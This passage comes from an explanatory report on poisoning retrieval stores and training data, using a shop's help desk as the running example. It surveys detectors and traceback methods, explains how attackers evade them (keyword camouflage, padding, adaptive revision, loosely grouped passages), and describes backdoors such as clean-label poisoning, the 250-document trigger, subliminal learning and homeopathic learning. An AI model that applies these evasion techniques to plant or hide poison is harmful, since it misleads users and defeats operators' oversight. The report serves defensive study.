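Perplexity gave a similar result. The new attack's documents had about the same median perplexity as the clean ones, while documents from one of the garbled attacks had much higher perplexity.

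Chen, He and colleagues also had a newer model, GPT-5 mini, rank documents by how natural and coherent they were. Each ranking contained documents from seven attacks, with their origins hidden. On a scale where 7 is the most natural, the new attack averaged between 5.5 and 5.8 when it targeted a single fact, and the most garbled attack averaged below 2. The rankings contained no clean documents, so they don't show whether a judge could pick the most natural poisoned text out of a real store.

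GPT-4o mini is a small model from 2024. A current model would probably recognise more false biomedical claims because it has learned more biomedicine. That knowledge would not help it detect a false refund period for the shop, because it is unlikely to have learned the real one.

### The same detector in a different store

A detector that works in one store can fail in another. In *Semantic Chameleon*, Thornton (2026) planted documents about computer attacks, such as ways to bypass a login, in a collection of 67,941 documents from a forum for security specialists and in another of 96,561 Wikipedia articles.

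Two of the detectors examined each document's content. The first looked for rare words, and the second measured the distance between a document's embedding and the collection's average embedding. Thornton summarised their performance with the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and is high only if a detector catches most of the poisoned documents and most of the documents it flags are poisoned.

| Detector | Wikipedia | Security forum | Ratio |
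|---|---|---|---|
| Rare words | 0.400 | 0.010 | 40 |
| Distance from the average embedding | 0.182 | 0.014 | 13 |

A third detector, which looked for documents that the system often retrieved together, had the largest ratio, 62.

The rare-word result follows from how such detectors score words. They typically take the logarithm of the number of documents divided by the number that contain the word. If "bypass" occurs in one Wikipedia article in 2,000 but in one forum post in ten, its score is 7.6 in Wikipedia and 2.3 on the forum. The same planted document therefore has ordinary vocabulary on the forum, an effect Thornton calls keyword camouflage. It would also work in the shop's store, where hundreds of passages may contain the words "refund", "return" and "days".

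The exact ratios are less reliable than the explanation. Thornton used only nine attacks per collection, and some of the figures are hard to reconcile. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, the rare-word detector reportedly caught 67% of the planted documents on the forum and all of them in Wikipedia, which is a much smaller gap. Catching two of three planted documents with 68 false alarms would give an F1 score of about 0.05, five times the best score reported for the forum.

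Kumar and Sahaym, using different data, also found that detection depended on the collection. Their GPT-2 perplexity filter missed 6% of the planted passages in a medical collection, 55% in a legal one, and all of them in a financial one and in Natural Questions. They wrote the medical, legal and financial poison themselves from a published template, so some of the variation may come from its wording.

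The shop could measure a detector on its own vector store by planting harmless test passages and counting how many the detector flags. This would give a realistic false-positive rate if the rest of the vector store were clean. The true-positive rate would apply only to the kinds of poison the employees had thought of.

### High test scores and low theoretical limits

Kumar and Sahaym also reviewed 21 published evaluations of defences against poisoned passages to find the clues behind the high scores. In at least eight, the planted passages contained the exact question. In five others, they had an unusual length or repeated the same text several times. Such clues make the distance between poisoned and clean text large, so a high detection rate is compatible with the total variation bound.

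Kumar and Sahaym measured how much one of these clues matters by deleting only the copied question from the passages that Zou and colleagues had published for Natural Questions. They tested RAGuard, a filter that looks for passages that are unusually similar to the question or whose two halves differ in perplexity. The deletion raised RAGuard's miss rate from 19% to 76%, while its false-positive rate stayed at about 6%. The retriever still returned 93% of the shortened passages for their questions. That collection had only 24,295 documents, and Kumar and Sahaym expect the retriever to return fewer of the passages from a collection of millions.

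In the medical collection, the planted passages were so much shorter than the clean ones that a detector that only counted words caught all of them without a false alarm. A detector that Kumar and Sahaym had trained also caught them all, but it missed 98.6% of them after the researchers padded them to a normal length with shuffled words from clean text.

Its AUROC was still 95% because it scored most planted passages higher than clean ones, but nearly all the scores had fallen below the threshold. A new threshold with a false-positive rate of 5% would have reduced the misses to 32%. Reporting only the AUROC would have hidden the failure. Of the 21 evaluations, 12, including FilterRAG's, gave no false-positive rate for the threshold they used.

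The tests also had a far higher share of poison than the shop's store. Edemacu and colleagues gave their filters two poisoned and two clean passages per question, and GPT-4o mini judged equal numbers of clean and poisoned documents. Even the full collections that Kumar and Sahaym used were 1.5% to 2.3% poisoned, at least 2,900 times the shop's share.

The Mahalanobis detector's published true-positive rate was about 98%, and the choice of threshold sets its false-positive rate at about 5% for passages like the anchors. If half the passages are poisoned, about 95% of its alarms are real. In the shop's store, it would flag on average 4.9 of the five planted passages and about 50,000 clean ones, so only one alarm in about 10,200 would be real. At a minute per passage, an employee would need more than 800 hours to read them all. The number of false alarms could be higher, because a clean passage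 about delivery charges may also be far from anchors about refunds.

The detector does better if the shop uses it only for chosen questions, as its designers intended. Among 200 passages about refunds, it would produce 4.9 hits and about ten false alarms, so one alarm in three would be real. This assumes that it would catch the false refund rule as often as it caught the medical passages, which is doubtful.

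Filters that run when a customer asks a question, such as RAGuard and FilterRAG, don't leave an employee with a long list to check, but their false alarms can still remove information the customer needs. If a filter had a false-positive rate of 6.5% and its errors were independent, it would drop at least one of five clean passages for about 29% of questions. Often another passage would contain the same information, but if the refund rule appears in only one passage and the filter drops it, the customer gets no answer or a guess.

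Detectors also score highly because the attackers in their tests don't adapt to the defence. Only three of the 21 evaluations described deleting the copied question from an attack that normally includes it, and none of the three gave a false-positive rate. Kumar and Sahaym tested their own detector against a simulated attacker that could check whether the detector accepted a passage and revise the passage if it didn't. About 98% of the resulting passages got past the detector.

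They also tested passages similar to the shop's false refund rule. They edited genuine passages to change only the targeted fact, and matched the length of the clean text. On Natural Questions, their detector missed 95% of these passages, and its AUROC was 52%, barely better than chance. The retriever still returned 86% of the passages for their questions.

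## Experiments with detectors that compare documents or watch their effect

An adversary can write a false refund rule that looks like any genuine passage. But if five such passages support the same answer, they also look like each other, and each pushes the model towards "90 days". A detector that compares passages or measures their effect on the model can use this information, so it doesn't have the limits of one that reads each passage separately. It is still difficult to build because genuine passages also resemble each other and change answers.

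### Groups of similar passages

Group detectors usually compare only the passages the retriever returns for one question, and poison isn't rare among those. Five planted passages make up 0.0005% of the shop's store, but they could be half or all of the passages retrieved for a question about refunds.

Kim, Lee and Koo (2025), in *Rescuing the Unpoisoned*, describe a filter called RAGDefender, which estimates how many of the retrieved passages are planted and then picks them out. For questions that a single passage can answer, it works as follows:

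1. A clustering program splits the passages into two groups by the similarity of their embeddings.
2. RAGDefender picks the five most prominent words in the retrieved text and counts the passages that contain more than half of them. If at most half of the passages do, it takes the size of the smaller group as the number of planted passages, N. Otherwise it takes the size of the larger group.
3. It finds the N(N − 1)/2 most similar pairs of passages, which is the number of pairs that N passages can form. Each passage scores the sum of its squared similarities in these pairs, and RAGDefender removes the N passages with the highest scores.

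Suppose the model would read three planted passages and two genuine ones, and RAGDefender correctly estimates N = 3. If every pair of planted passages has a similarity of 0.97 and no other pair exceeds 0.60, the three most similar pairs contain only planted passages. Each planted passage scores 2 × 0.97², or about 1.88, and the genuine passages score zero.

Kim and colleagues tested the filter on Natural Questions with 20 planted passages for every five clean ones. It cut the attack success rate against Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro from 89% to 2%. The filter needs no extra calls to a language model and takes less than a second per question. It also worked fairly well when the attacker made the planted passages less alike, cutting the success rate on MS-MARCO from 97% to 15%.

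The clean passages in these tests were unusually easy to tell apart from the planted ones. Each question came with one clean passage that contained the answer and several that were only loosely related. On MS-MARCO, the average similarity was 0.309 between clean passages and 0.976 between planted ones. If a shop explained its refund rule on several pages, its clean passages would be much more similar to each other.

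RAGDefender's method for single-passage questions also removes at least one passage even from a clean store, because the smaller of its two groups always contains at least one. Kim and colleagues report that when there was no attack, the filter kept the passage with the answer 97% of the time on Natural Questions.

*GuardRAG* (Jiao, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a filter that can leave all the passages in place. It retrieves ten passages instead of five, deletes near-duplicates and measures the distance from each remaining passage to its nearest neighbour. In one example, the question concerns a title that the goalkeeper Peter Schmeichel won in 1992, and five planted passages call him the world's best defender. Their nearest-neighbour distances run from 0.319 to 0.362, while those of the other five run from 0.611 to 0.951. GuardRAG finds the largest gap in the sorted distances, here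 between 0.362 and 0.611, and uses its midpoint, 0.486, as the threshold for grouping passages. The five planted passages form one group and the others stay separate.

GuardRAG then gives every group of at least three passages the score

S = cos(q, μ) × log(n + 1) / σ,

where q is the question's embedding, μ is the centre of the group, n is its size and σ is the average distance of its members from the centre. (A tiny constant added to σ prevents division by zero.) A large, tight group close to the question gets a high score, and GuardRAG removes the group with the highest one. If the threshold would exceed 0.702, a limit that Jiao and colleagues derived from typical distances between clean passages, GuardRAG forms no groups and removes nothing further.

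The defence relies on planted passages grouping together. In 862 of 900 test cases, covering three attacks and three collections, all the retrieved planted passages fell into one group. When five passages were planted using Zou and colleagues' method, the attack's success rate with the defence averaged 4% on HotpotQA, 0.8% on Natural Questions and 8% on MS-MARCO across six models. Without a defence, it was 23% to 40% for GPT-4o and 77% to 87% for Llama 2 13B.

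An adversary can weaken the pattern by choosing passages that are less tightly grouped. Jiao and colleagues simulated an attacker that wrote 15 candidate passages and used GuardRAG's responses to choose five of them this way, and the attack's success rate with GuardRAG in place rose to 23%. An adversary could also plant only one or two passages, as in the single-passage attacks in the earlier experiments, since GuardRAG ignores groups that small.

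### When genuine passages agree

Similarity can show that passages agree, but it doesn't explain why. Five pages may give the same refund period because one adversary wrote them all, or because they all mention the shop's one refund policy.

This confusion can sharply reduce accuracy, as Jung and colleagues found when they tested TrustRAG on NeoQA, a collection of questions about invented news events. TrustRAG removes tight clusters and passages that conflict with the model's own knowledge. It removed 91.48% of the retrieved documents, and accuracy with a clean store fell from 29.13% to 5.79%. Reports of the same event naturally resemble each other, and a model has no knowledge of its own about invented events. Both conditions probably hold at the shop, where several pages repeat rules that the model has never learned.

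Jiao and colleagues measured the same drawback directly. GuardRAG removed 11.4% of ordinary clean passages, and the system answered 90% of the questions correctly. When they added reworded versions of the correct passages, which a well-maintained knowledge base might contain, GuardRAG removed 35.6% of the clean passages and accuracy fell to 72%. Exact copies did not cause this drop, because GuardRAG reduces each set of near-duplicates to one passage before it looks for groups.

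In another example, true and false passages end up in the same group. The question is which Pennsylvania county contains the town of Macungie. Five planted passages give Montgomery County, and four genuine ones give Lehigh County, the correct answer. All nine are about the same town, so their embeddings are close together. The threshold came out at 0.697, just under the limit, and GuardRAG removed all nine, leaving only an advertisement for apartments. The model still gave the correct county, presumably from memory, but it could not answer a question about the shop's refund period that way.

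GuardRAG could even help an adversary. Suppose three of the shop's pages explain the 30-day rule in similar words, and an adversary plants one passage that makes the 90-day claim in quite different words. The filter could remove the three true passages as a suspicious group and leave the false one.

### Signs inside the model

A planted passage has to change the model's answer, so a detector can look for that change instead of for unusual text. Each layer of a language model computes lists of numbers, called activations, as it processes the input. Tan, Luan and colleagues (2024), in *RevPRAG*, recorded the activations at the last token of the input, just before the model began its answer. They trained a second network to place activations from correct answers close together and apart from those of poisoned answers. Their detector gives a new answer the label of the closest of 100 labelled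 examples.

The detector caught between 97% and 99.9% of the poisoned answers on the same three question collections, with five models of up to 13 billion parameters. Its false-positive rate was mostly 1% to 2% but reached 7% for one model on HotpotQA. It worked almost as well when only one of the five retrieved passages was planted, catching 97% to 99% of the poisoned answers in a test with three of the models. Unlike the group detectors, it therefore doesn't need several planted passages.

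It is less clear what the detector recognises. Its training examples were correct answers based on accurate passages and false answers based on planted ones, with no false answers based on honest mistakes, such as an outdated price list. The activations may therefore show only that an answer is wrong, or that a passage contradicts what the model learned in training, not that someone planted the passage. Many test questions also concern public facts that a model may remember, but a model that has never learned the shop's refund period may process "90 days" much like "30 days".

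The shop would also need access to the model's activations. Tan and colleagues note that their method requires a model whose internals can be inspected, so a shop that pays for a commercial model over the internet would have to rely on the provider to run the method.

Checking answers instead of stored passages raises the base rate, because an adversary usually wants to corrupt an answer that people ask for. Suppose the help desk gets 10,000 questions a day, 200 of them about refunds, and the planted passages change every refund answer. A detector with a true-positive rate of 98% and a false-positive rate of 1% would raise 196 real alarms and 98 false ones, so two-thirds of its alarms would be real. If the adversary targeted a question that only one customer asks per day, there would be about 100 false alarms for each real one.

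### Words that drive an answer

*Tracing Target Answers in Poisoned Retrieval Corpora via Token Influence Attribution* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents TRACE, a program that looks for the individual words that most influence an answer. For each token in a retrieved passage, TRACE calculates how strongly a small change in the token's embedding would affect the probability that the model writes "Yes, the answer is:". It keeps the five most influential tokens in each passage, leaving out punctuation, very common words and words from the question.

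A word or phrase that is on the list for several passages becomes a candidate. TRACE repeats the calculation with the candidate in place of the fixed phrase, and it raises an alarm if the same influential words turn up in several passages again. If five planted passages all give 90 days as the refund period, TRACE should find a word like "90". An employee can then use the word in the alarm to look up the one fact it concerns.

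With balanced settings, TRACE detected 88% of attacks and raised a false alarm for 13% of clean questions. In 81% of attacks, the words it reported included part of the attacker's answer. Stricter settings lowered the false-alarm rate to 7.7%.

Agreement among genuine passages again caused errors. The researchers collected 17 questions for which at least three clean passages supported the correct answer and tested them with three models. TRACE raised a false alarm in 39% of these tests. It looks for words that several passages make the model more likely to use, and these can include a correct refund period repeated on several pages.

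According to the paper, false alarms will outnumber real ones when attacks are rare, and TRACE should be used only to choose cases that deserve a closer look. The paper also lists attacks with a single planted passage as outside the method's tested range.

### Tracing a wrong answer to its source

Suppose a customer complains that the help desk promised a refund within 90 days and the shop then refused it. The employee now knows which question to investigate and which answer was wrong. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Traceback of Poisoning Attacks to Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, use these two pieces of information in a system called RAGForensics:

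1. The retriever fetches the top five passages for the customer's question.
2. For each passage, a language model receives the question, the wrong answer and that passage alone. The prompt asks whether the passage tries to induce the wrong answer, and tells the model to disregard whether the answer is true.
3. RAGForensics sets aside every passage for which the model replies yes.
4. The retriever searches again without those passages, so lower-ranked ones move up. The process repeats until RAGForensics has found five passages that don't support the wrong answer.

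The repetition matters because an adversary may have planted more passages than the model reads at once. If there were 12 and the employee deleted only the top five, the next five could then produce the same wrong answer.

The researchers tested RAGForensics on 50 wrong answers for each combination of three attacks and three collections, with GPT-4o mini as the judge. RAGForensics missed at most 3.2% of the planted passages and wrongly flagged at most 2.7% of the clean ones. On Natural Questions, it remained accurate when they increased the number of planted passages per question from five to 40.

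These results are much better than per-document inspection with the same model. In the *MIRAGE* experiment, GPT-4o mini caught only 1.1% of documents made with Zou and colleagues' method. That test used biomedical documents, so the figures are not strictly comparable, but the judge in RAGForensics also has an easier task. It only has to tell whether a passage supports a given answer, not recognise an adversary's work.

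The complaint also changes the base rate. A flag from a detector with a true-positive rate of 95% and a false-positive rate of 1% multiplies the odds that a passage is planted by 95. For a random passage from the shop's store, the odds start at about one to 200,000 and rise to only one to 2,100. If one of the five passages retrieved for the customer's question is planted, the odds start at one to four and rise to 95 to four. The share of flags that are correct is then

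0.2 × 0.95 / (0.2 × 0.95 + 0.8 × 0.01) = 0.190 / 0.198 ≈ 96%.

The detector is the same, but with only five passages to check, the employee hardly needs it and could compare each one with the official refund policy.

This calculation assumes that poison caused the wrong answer. Customers also complain when the model makes up an answer, misreads a passage or uses an old page. If only one complaint in 50 results from an attack with one planted passage, 0.4% of the passages retrieved for complaints are planted. About 28% of the detector's flags are then correct, which is still far better than one in 2,100.

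RAGForensics includes a test for complaints that were not caused by an attack. It removes the flagged passages and runs the question again, and if the wrong answer comes back, Zhang and colleagues attribute it to the model itself. The test does not distinguish a planted passage from an honest mistake in the store. An old Christmas page that offers 90 days also supports the wrong answer, so the judge should flag it too. The shop would be right to remove the page, but it would not know whether to look for an intruder.

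The judge checks one passage at a time, so in a split-knowledge attack it could also flag the genuine Gold rule that mentions 90 days and clear the planted sentence about membership.

Some attackers can deliberately mislead the judge. *Who Taught the Lie?* (Zhang, Xin and colleagues, 2025), a later study by much of the same team, tested RAGForensics on attacks whose passages contain instructions that make a system refuse to answer. For one such attack, Phantom, RAGForensics missed 79% of the planted passages on Natural Questions and 87% on HotpotQA. On Natural Questions, Phantom still succeeded 90% of the time after the researchers removed everything RAGForensics had flagged.

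Their replacement, RAGOrigin, does not ask a model for a verdict on each passage. It takes the passages in batches of five, in order of similarity to the question, and checks whether each batch by itself reproduces the wrong answer. It stops when half of the batches it has tried do not. Each passage in these batches then gets a score that averages three measurements, put on a common scale:

- how close its embedding is to the question's;
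- how well it allows a small language model to predict the question;
- how probable it makes the wrong answer.

A clustering program splits the passages into two groups by score, and RAGOrigin flags the group with the higher average as planted. Across nine attacks and five collections, it missed at most about 1% of the planted passages and wrongly flagged at most 3% of the clean ones. However, one group will always have a higher average, so RAGOrigin can flag clean passages if the wrong answer had some other cause. The shop would need to establish first that there had been an attack.

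An investigation may also depend on a retrieval log, a record of the passages that the model received for each question. A complaint can arrive weeks after the answer, and if the false text came from the customer wiki and the next night's crawl replaced it, a new search will find only the corrected page. A log that keeps the text of the passages preserves the evidence. Once the employee has found a planted passage, they can also use the log to find which other questions retrieved it, so the shop can contact the customers who may have received a wrong answer.

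Logs are less useful for discovering an attack that nobody has reported, because the system retrieves a planted refund rule for the same questions as the genuine one. Thornton's detector looked for documents that the system often retrieved together, but its performance depended heavily on the collection.

All these methods trace poison only after someone has noticed a wrong answer. At the shop, that could take a long time. A customer who hears that the limit is 90 days has no reason to object until the shop refuses a refund, and the fraudster who planted the rule will not report it. If a planted review makes the help desk favour one vacuum cleaner over another, customers may never complain, because they may not be able to tell that anything is wrong. RAGForensics also cannot trace attacks that aim for any wrong answer rather than a particular one, because the reported answer then gives too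 little information about which passages caused it.

### Counting the answers that a defence makes worse

A filter changes what the model reads, so it can cause wrong answers as well as prevent them. Comparing the attack success rate with and without the filter shows only the net change. To separate the two effects, Dahal and Xiong save four answers to every question, from a clean store and a poisoned one, each with and without the defence. With the poisoned store, a defence *prevents* a false answer if the model gives the attacker's answer only without the defence, and *introduces* one if the model gives it only with the defence.

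On 100 HotpotQA questions with one planted passage each, TrustRAG prevented 20 false answers and introduced 20 others. The success rate was 60% both before and after, so TrustRAG would have appeared to have no effect in an ordinary evaluation.

But these counts come from string matching, so they include answers that mention the false claim only to reject it. Dahal and Xiong read all 40 pairs of answers and confirmed 16 of the preventions but only six of the introductions. In the other 14 supposed introductions, the model mentioned the false answer while questioning or rejecting the planted evidence. TrustRAG therefore prevented more false answers than it introduced.

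They then had GPT-4o mini judge whether each answer endorsed the false claim. The table shows the number of false answers per 100 questions for each method, with one planted passage per question. The "warning" is an instruction to the model to be careful with unreliable evidence.

| Defence | HotpotQA, string match | HotpotQA, endorsed | Natural Questions, string match | Natural Questions, endorsed |
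|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60 | 35 | 64 | 42 |
| TrustRAG | 60 | 11 | 46 | 7 |
| Warning | 72 | 61 | 70 | 55 |

TrustRAG looks much better when the count includes only endorsed answers. The judge was uncertain about nine or ten of the HotpotQA answers in each of the first two rows, so the true counts may be somewhat higher. The warning made the results worse by either measure, which suggests that a shop should not rely on telling its model to be careful.

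A defence can also appear to reduce harm when only the answers from the clean store have changed. If harm is measured as the increase in false answers from the clean store to the poisoned one, string matching shows that TrustRAG reduced it by 12 percentage points on HotpotQA. But the number of false answers from the poisoned store stayed the same. The whole reduction came from the clean store, where 12 more answers per 100 contained the attacker's answer. Dahal and Xiong therefore report the change in each store as well as the difference between the two changes.

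They also found that whether a detector works can depend on the number of planted passages. One detector blocked an answer if the retrieval scores looked suspicious, with a threshold meant to give a false-positive rate of 1%. It blocked 59 of 60 false answers when one passage was planted and none when five were. A lone passage that copies the question probably stands out from four ordinary ones, while five such passages all have similar scores.

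Group detectors tend to have the opposite weakness, which is that they miss a passage planted alone. On HotpotQA, TrustRAG reduced the string-match count from 96 to 32 when each question had five planted passages, but did not reduce it when each had only one. An attacker who knows which kind of detector is in use can choose the number of passages to evade it. Running both kinds would make that choice harder, but every ordinary question would then go through two filters, each with its own false alarms.

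## Experiments on poisoned training data

An employee who investigates a wrong answer from the help desk can start with the few passages given to the model. Suppose the shop instead fine-tunes its model on old support tickets, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples. Any ticket may have contributed to a wrong answer, and no log records which ones did. Researchers have studied poisoned training data for longer than they have studied vector stores, and they have found that poisoned examples there can also look like clean ones. Some contain no visible trace of what the model learns from them.

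### Correctly labelled pictures

In many early attacks on image classifiers, the adversary gave pictures false labels, so a person who checked the labels could find the poison. *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks* (Shafahi, Huang and colleagues, 2018) describes clean-label poisoning, an attack in which every picture has the right label and looks ordinary.

The adversary picks a target, such as a photograph of a fish that the model should mistake for a dog. They then take an ordinary photograph of a dog and make small changes to its pixels. If t is the target, b the dog photograph and f(x) the list of numbers that the network computes for a picture x just before its final layer, the poisoned picture is the x that minimises

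|f(x) − f(t)|² + β|x − b|².

The first term is small when the network's internal representation of x is close to that of the fish. The second is small when x still looks like the original dog, and β sets the balance between the two terms. A person sees a dog and correctly labels x "dog". Training then shifts the boundary between the classes to put x on the dog side, and the fish, which has nearly the same internal representation, ends up on that side too.

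Shafahi and colleagues first tested the case in which the developer keeps an existing network and retrains only its last layer. They ran the attack 1,099 times with different targets, and it succeeded every time with just one poisoned picture among 1,801 training pictures. Accuracy on other pictures fell by an average of 0.2 percentage points from 99.5%. The attack always succeeded partly because the last layer had 2,048 adjustable weights, more than the number of training pictures, so it could fit every picture exactly.

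When the researchers retrained all the layers, a single poisoned picture failed. The network adjusted its earlier layers until it represented the altered dog as a dog again, without changing how it represented the fish. To prevent this, the researchers used about 50 poisoned pictures and blended a faint copy of the target into each, which raised the success rate to about 60%. The blending brings back a visible trace, though they judged a copy at 30% opacity hard to notice in many pictures. A copy at 50% was plain to see. *MetaPoison* (2020) later extended clean-label poisoning to networks trained from scratch.

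The adversary in these tests knew the network and its parameters, which is realistic when a developer builds on a public model. The adversary did not need access to the labelling process, and could leave the poisoned pictures online for a crawler to collect or serve them from an expired domain. Checking the labels would not expose these pictures, because their labels are correct.

### Filters that look for outliers

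Statistical filters can also miss poisoned data if the attacker plans for them. These filters remove the most unusual training examples, on the reasoning that an example has to differ from clean data to change what a model learns. In *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018) tested five such filters, each of which discarded the most anomalous 5% of every class. Existing attacks, which had been designed without filters in mind, all failed. Koh and colleagues then designed three attacks to evade the filters, and these got past all five.

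The attacks used a different method against each of two groups of filters. Filters in the first group evaluate an example partly by the examples around it, so the attacks placed poisoned examples close together. One such filter measures the distance from each example to its fifth-nearest neighbour and discards those with large distances. If six poisoned examples are close together, each has five near neighbours, so the filter keeps them all, however far they are from the rest of the data.

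Koh and colleagues prove that an adversary who repeats just two poisoned examples, one in each class, can produce any model that they could produce with many different ones. The proof covers two common types of classifier and assumes that the filter's limits stay fixed and have a suitable shape. The adversary can also add a little random variation to each copy, so that a defender can't remove the poison by deleting exact duplicates.

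The second group of filters measures distance from the average of a class. A small amount of poison can't move that average much, so clustering the poisoned examples doesn't help the adversary. But because the average is stable, the adversary can predict the filter's limit and then search for the most harmful examples within it.

Koh and colleagues added about 124 poisoned messages to a collection of 4,137 emails, an addition of 3%. The error rate of a spam filter trained on the poisoned collection rose from 3% to 24%, even with the defences in place. When they poisoned film reviews, the error rate of a classifier that separates positive from negative reviews rose from 12% to 29%.

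These results are for a strong adversary who knew the clean data, the training method and the test questions. The poisoned "emails" were also just lists of word counts. Koh and colleagues acknowledge that these might not correspond to any grammatical message, so a person could have found them odd. The explanation still applies to vector stores. Outlier filters suit errors that arise independently, such as typing mistakes, but an adversary can coordinate the documents it plants. Five planted passages that lie close together would look normal to a filter based on neighbours, though a group detector such as GuardRAG would flag them because they are so close.

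### The 250-document experiment

Language models learn from far more text than these classifiers, and researchers long described the amount of poison an attack needs as a percentage of the training data. For a large model, even 0.1% is a huge amount of text for an adversary to plant. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested whether a percentage is the right measure. They were mainly from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute.

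The researchers trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch, using about 20 tokens of text per parameter, or 260 billion for the largest. They added 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents to each training set. Each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and several hundred random tokens. The researchers wanted to create a backdoor that made the model produce gibberish after the trigger and write normally otherwise. They trained 72 models in total, including repeat runs and runs with other dataset sizes.

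The backdoor's effect was measured as the increase in the perplexity of the models' output when the trigger was present, and an increase of more than 50 counted as a success. The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents. With 250 it worked at every model size, and the increase exceeded 200. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest, so the largest model was not protected by having more than 20 times as much clean text.

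Souly and colleagues found the same pattern when they fine-tuned existing models to obey harmful requests that contained a trigger. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference to the attack's success, which depended on the number of poisoned examples.

The documents in the main experiment were easy to recognise because they contained several hundred random tokens in a row, which have a very high perplexity. A simple filter for garbled text might have removed them all. The experiment therefore shows how few documents an attack can need, but it doesn't show whether those documents could go undetected.

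However, if an adversary could achieve the same with a constant number of fluent documents, detection would become harder as datasets grow. The earlier bound on detecting any poison in a whole collection depends on nε²χ², where ε is the poisoned share of the n documents. With a fixed number m of poisoned documents, ε is m/n, so nε² equals m²/n, which becomes 20 times smaller when the collection is 20 times larger. Similarly, in the vector store experiments, five poisoned passages per question still worked in a store of 21 million.

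Some attacks need more than 250 poisoned examples. *SilentCall* (2026) describes 161 fine-tuning runs meant to give a model a hidden habit of misusing its software tools. None succeeded with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, even when those made up almost half of the data. Success became common at about 1,000. Here too, the number of poisoned examples mattered more than their share of the data.

Souly and colleagues also left open whether such backdoors survive the further training that turns a raw language model into an assistant. In their tests, more training on clean text slowly weakened a backdoor that switched the model's language. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) reports that a backdoor survived further training on clean data in models of 1.7 billion and 4 billion parameters, but 0.1% of the original data was poisoned, a far larger share.

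### Traits hidden in lists of numbers

In 2025, Cloud and colleagues described an effect called subliminal learning, in which a model picks up a trait from text that never mentions it. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, repeated the experiment in several variations. The basic procedure has four steps:

1. Researchers tell one model, the teacher, that it loves cats, and ask it to continue sequences of three-digit numbers.
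2. They discard every reply that contains anything but numbers and separators.
3. They fine-tune a second model, the student, on 10,000 of the remaining replies. The student never sees the instruction about cats.
4. They ask the student for its favourite animal, and it answers "cat" much more often than before.

The information about cats lies in slight differences between the numbers the teacher model generated and those the student model would have generated, so an inspector could not find it by reading a list such as "412, 533, 654".

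Nief and colleagues found the effect fragile. They fine-tuned the students with LoRA, a method that leaves a model's parameters fixed and trains a small set of additional ones. The effect was weak with too few or too many additional parameters, and it disappeared when they trained all the model's parameters instead. It also depended on whether the model's default opening instructions were present. In their test with wolves, the word appeared in 8.9% of answers before fine-tuning. After they fine-tuned students with those instructions, it appeared in up to 50.4% of answers when the instructions were present, but in at most about 13% when they were missing.

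The effect does not seem to be only a by-product of LoRA. In *Homeopathic Learning*, a November 2026 paper discussed below, one student model also acquired a trait from numbers when all its parameters were trained, although it lost the trait in most runs as training continued.

Number lists would stand out in a collection of support tickets, but ordinary text can carry hidden traits too. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) poisoned a set of short, harmless-looking answers to everyday requests. Models trained on these answers developed a liking for a particular country, politician or religion. None of the filters in the main comparison, including a language model given an exact description of the attack, flagged more than 6% of the poisoned examples. They flagged a similar share of clean examples. The same kinds of filter caught every example of a standard backdoor with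 an odd trigger word, so the filters were not defective.

Every example in the datasets in that comparison was poisoned, so they are a poor model of five poisoned documents in a million. Draganov and colleagues also found that the share of poisoned examples mattered, not the number, which is the reverse of the 250-document result. An adversary who controlled only a tiny part of a dataset would therefore probably fail with this attack.

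Questioning the trained models worked better than reading the data. When Draganov and colleagues asked the models directly about their preferences, a second model flagged a problem in every test, compared with 30% of tests on a clean model. The method did much worse when the preference appeared only after a trigger.

### Poison that needs clean data

Clean data usually weakens poison or leaves it unchanged. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) describe cases in *Homeopathic Learning* where poison has little effect until someone adds clean data. They told a teacher model to answer only in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers in reply to users called Michael. A student model fine-tuned on these lists alone never answered ordinary questions in German. They then mixed the same lists with 100,000 others that the teacher had written for other users without the German instruction. A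 new student fine-tuned on this mixture answered in German 72% of the time when the user's name was Michael, and never for other names.

Longer training from the added data does not explain the change. Training on only the poisoned lists for the same number of steps produced no German, and using 20 times as many poisoned lists produced German at a rate of at most 4%. When Clarke and colleagues kept the total at 30,000 lists, the rate peaked at about 59% with 30% of them poisoned, and was zero when all or none were poisoned.

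One suggested explanation is that clean examples help the student learn that German goes with the name Michael. In the poisoned data, the name and the number task always occur together, so the student can't tell which one goes with German, and it connects German with the task. The clean lists show the same task without German, which leaves the name as the explanation.

Clarke and colleagues express this in a simple statistical model. The share of the trait that the student shows in ordinary conversation with Michael is

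L = 1 / (1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q·n_c)),

where n_p and n_c are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples, and q runs from 0 for unrelated clean data to 1 for clean data that match the poison except for the trigger. The constants a and c measure how strongly the student resists connecting the trait with the task and with the name. The name is a small part of the prompt, so c is much larger than a.

With the illustrative values a = 50 and c = 1,500, the 5,000 poisoned lists alone give L = 1/(1 + 0.3 + 30), or about 3%. Adding 100,000 closely matching clean lists shrinks the last term from 30 to 0.015 and raises L to about 76%. If the clean data are unrelated, q is 0 and L stays at 3%. This is consistent with the experiments, where replacing the clean number lists with general instructions brought the German answers back to zero. However, one student learned the trait from poisoned data alone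 once it had about 50,000 examples, which should be impossible under the formula.

The effect also appeared in three settings without a teacher model. The table gives the share of responses that showed the trait when the trigger was present.

| Poisoned examples | Trait | Poison alone | With clean data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number lists | Answers in German | 0% | 72% |
| Outdated names of birds | Writes as if in the 19th century | 8.1% | 71.9% |
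| Solutions that cheat on a test | Gives harmful or hostile answers | 6.7% | 15.7% |
| Handwritten digits with a white patch, labelled 7 | Reads other patched digits as 7 | 9.8% | 60.5% |

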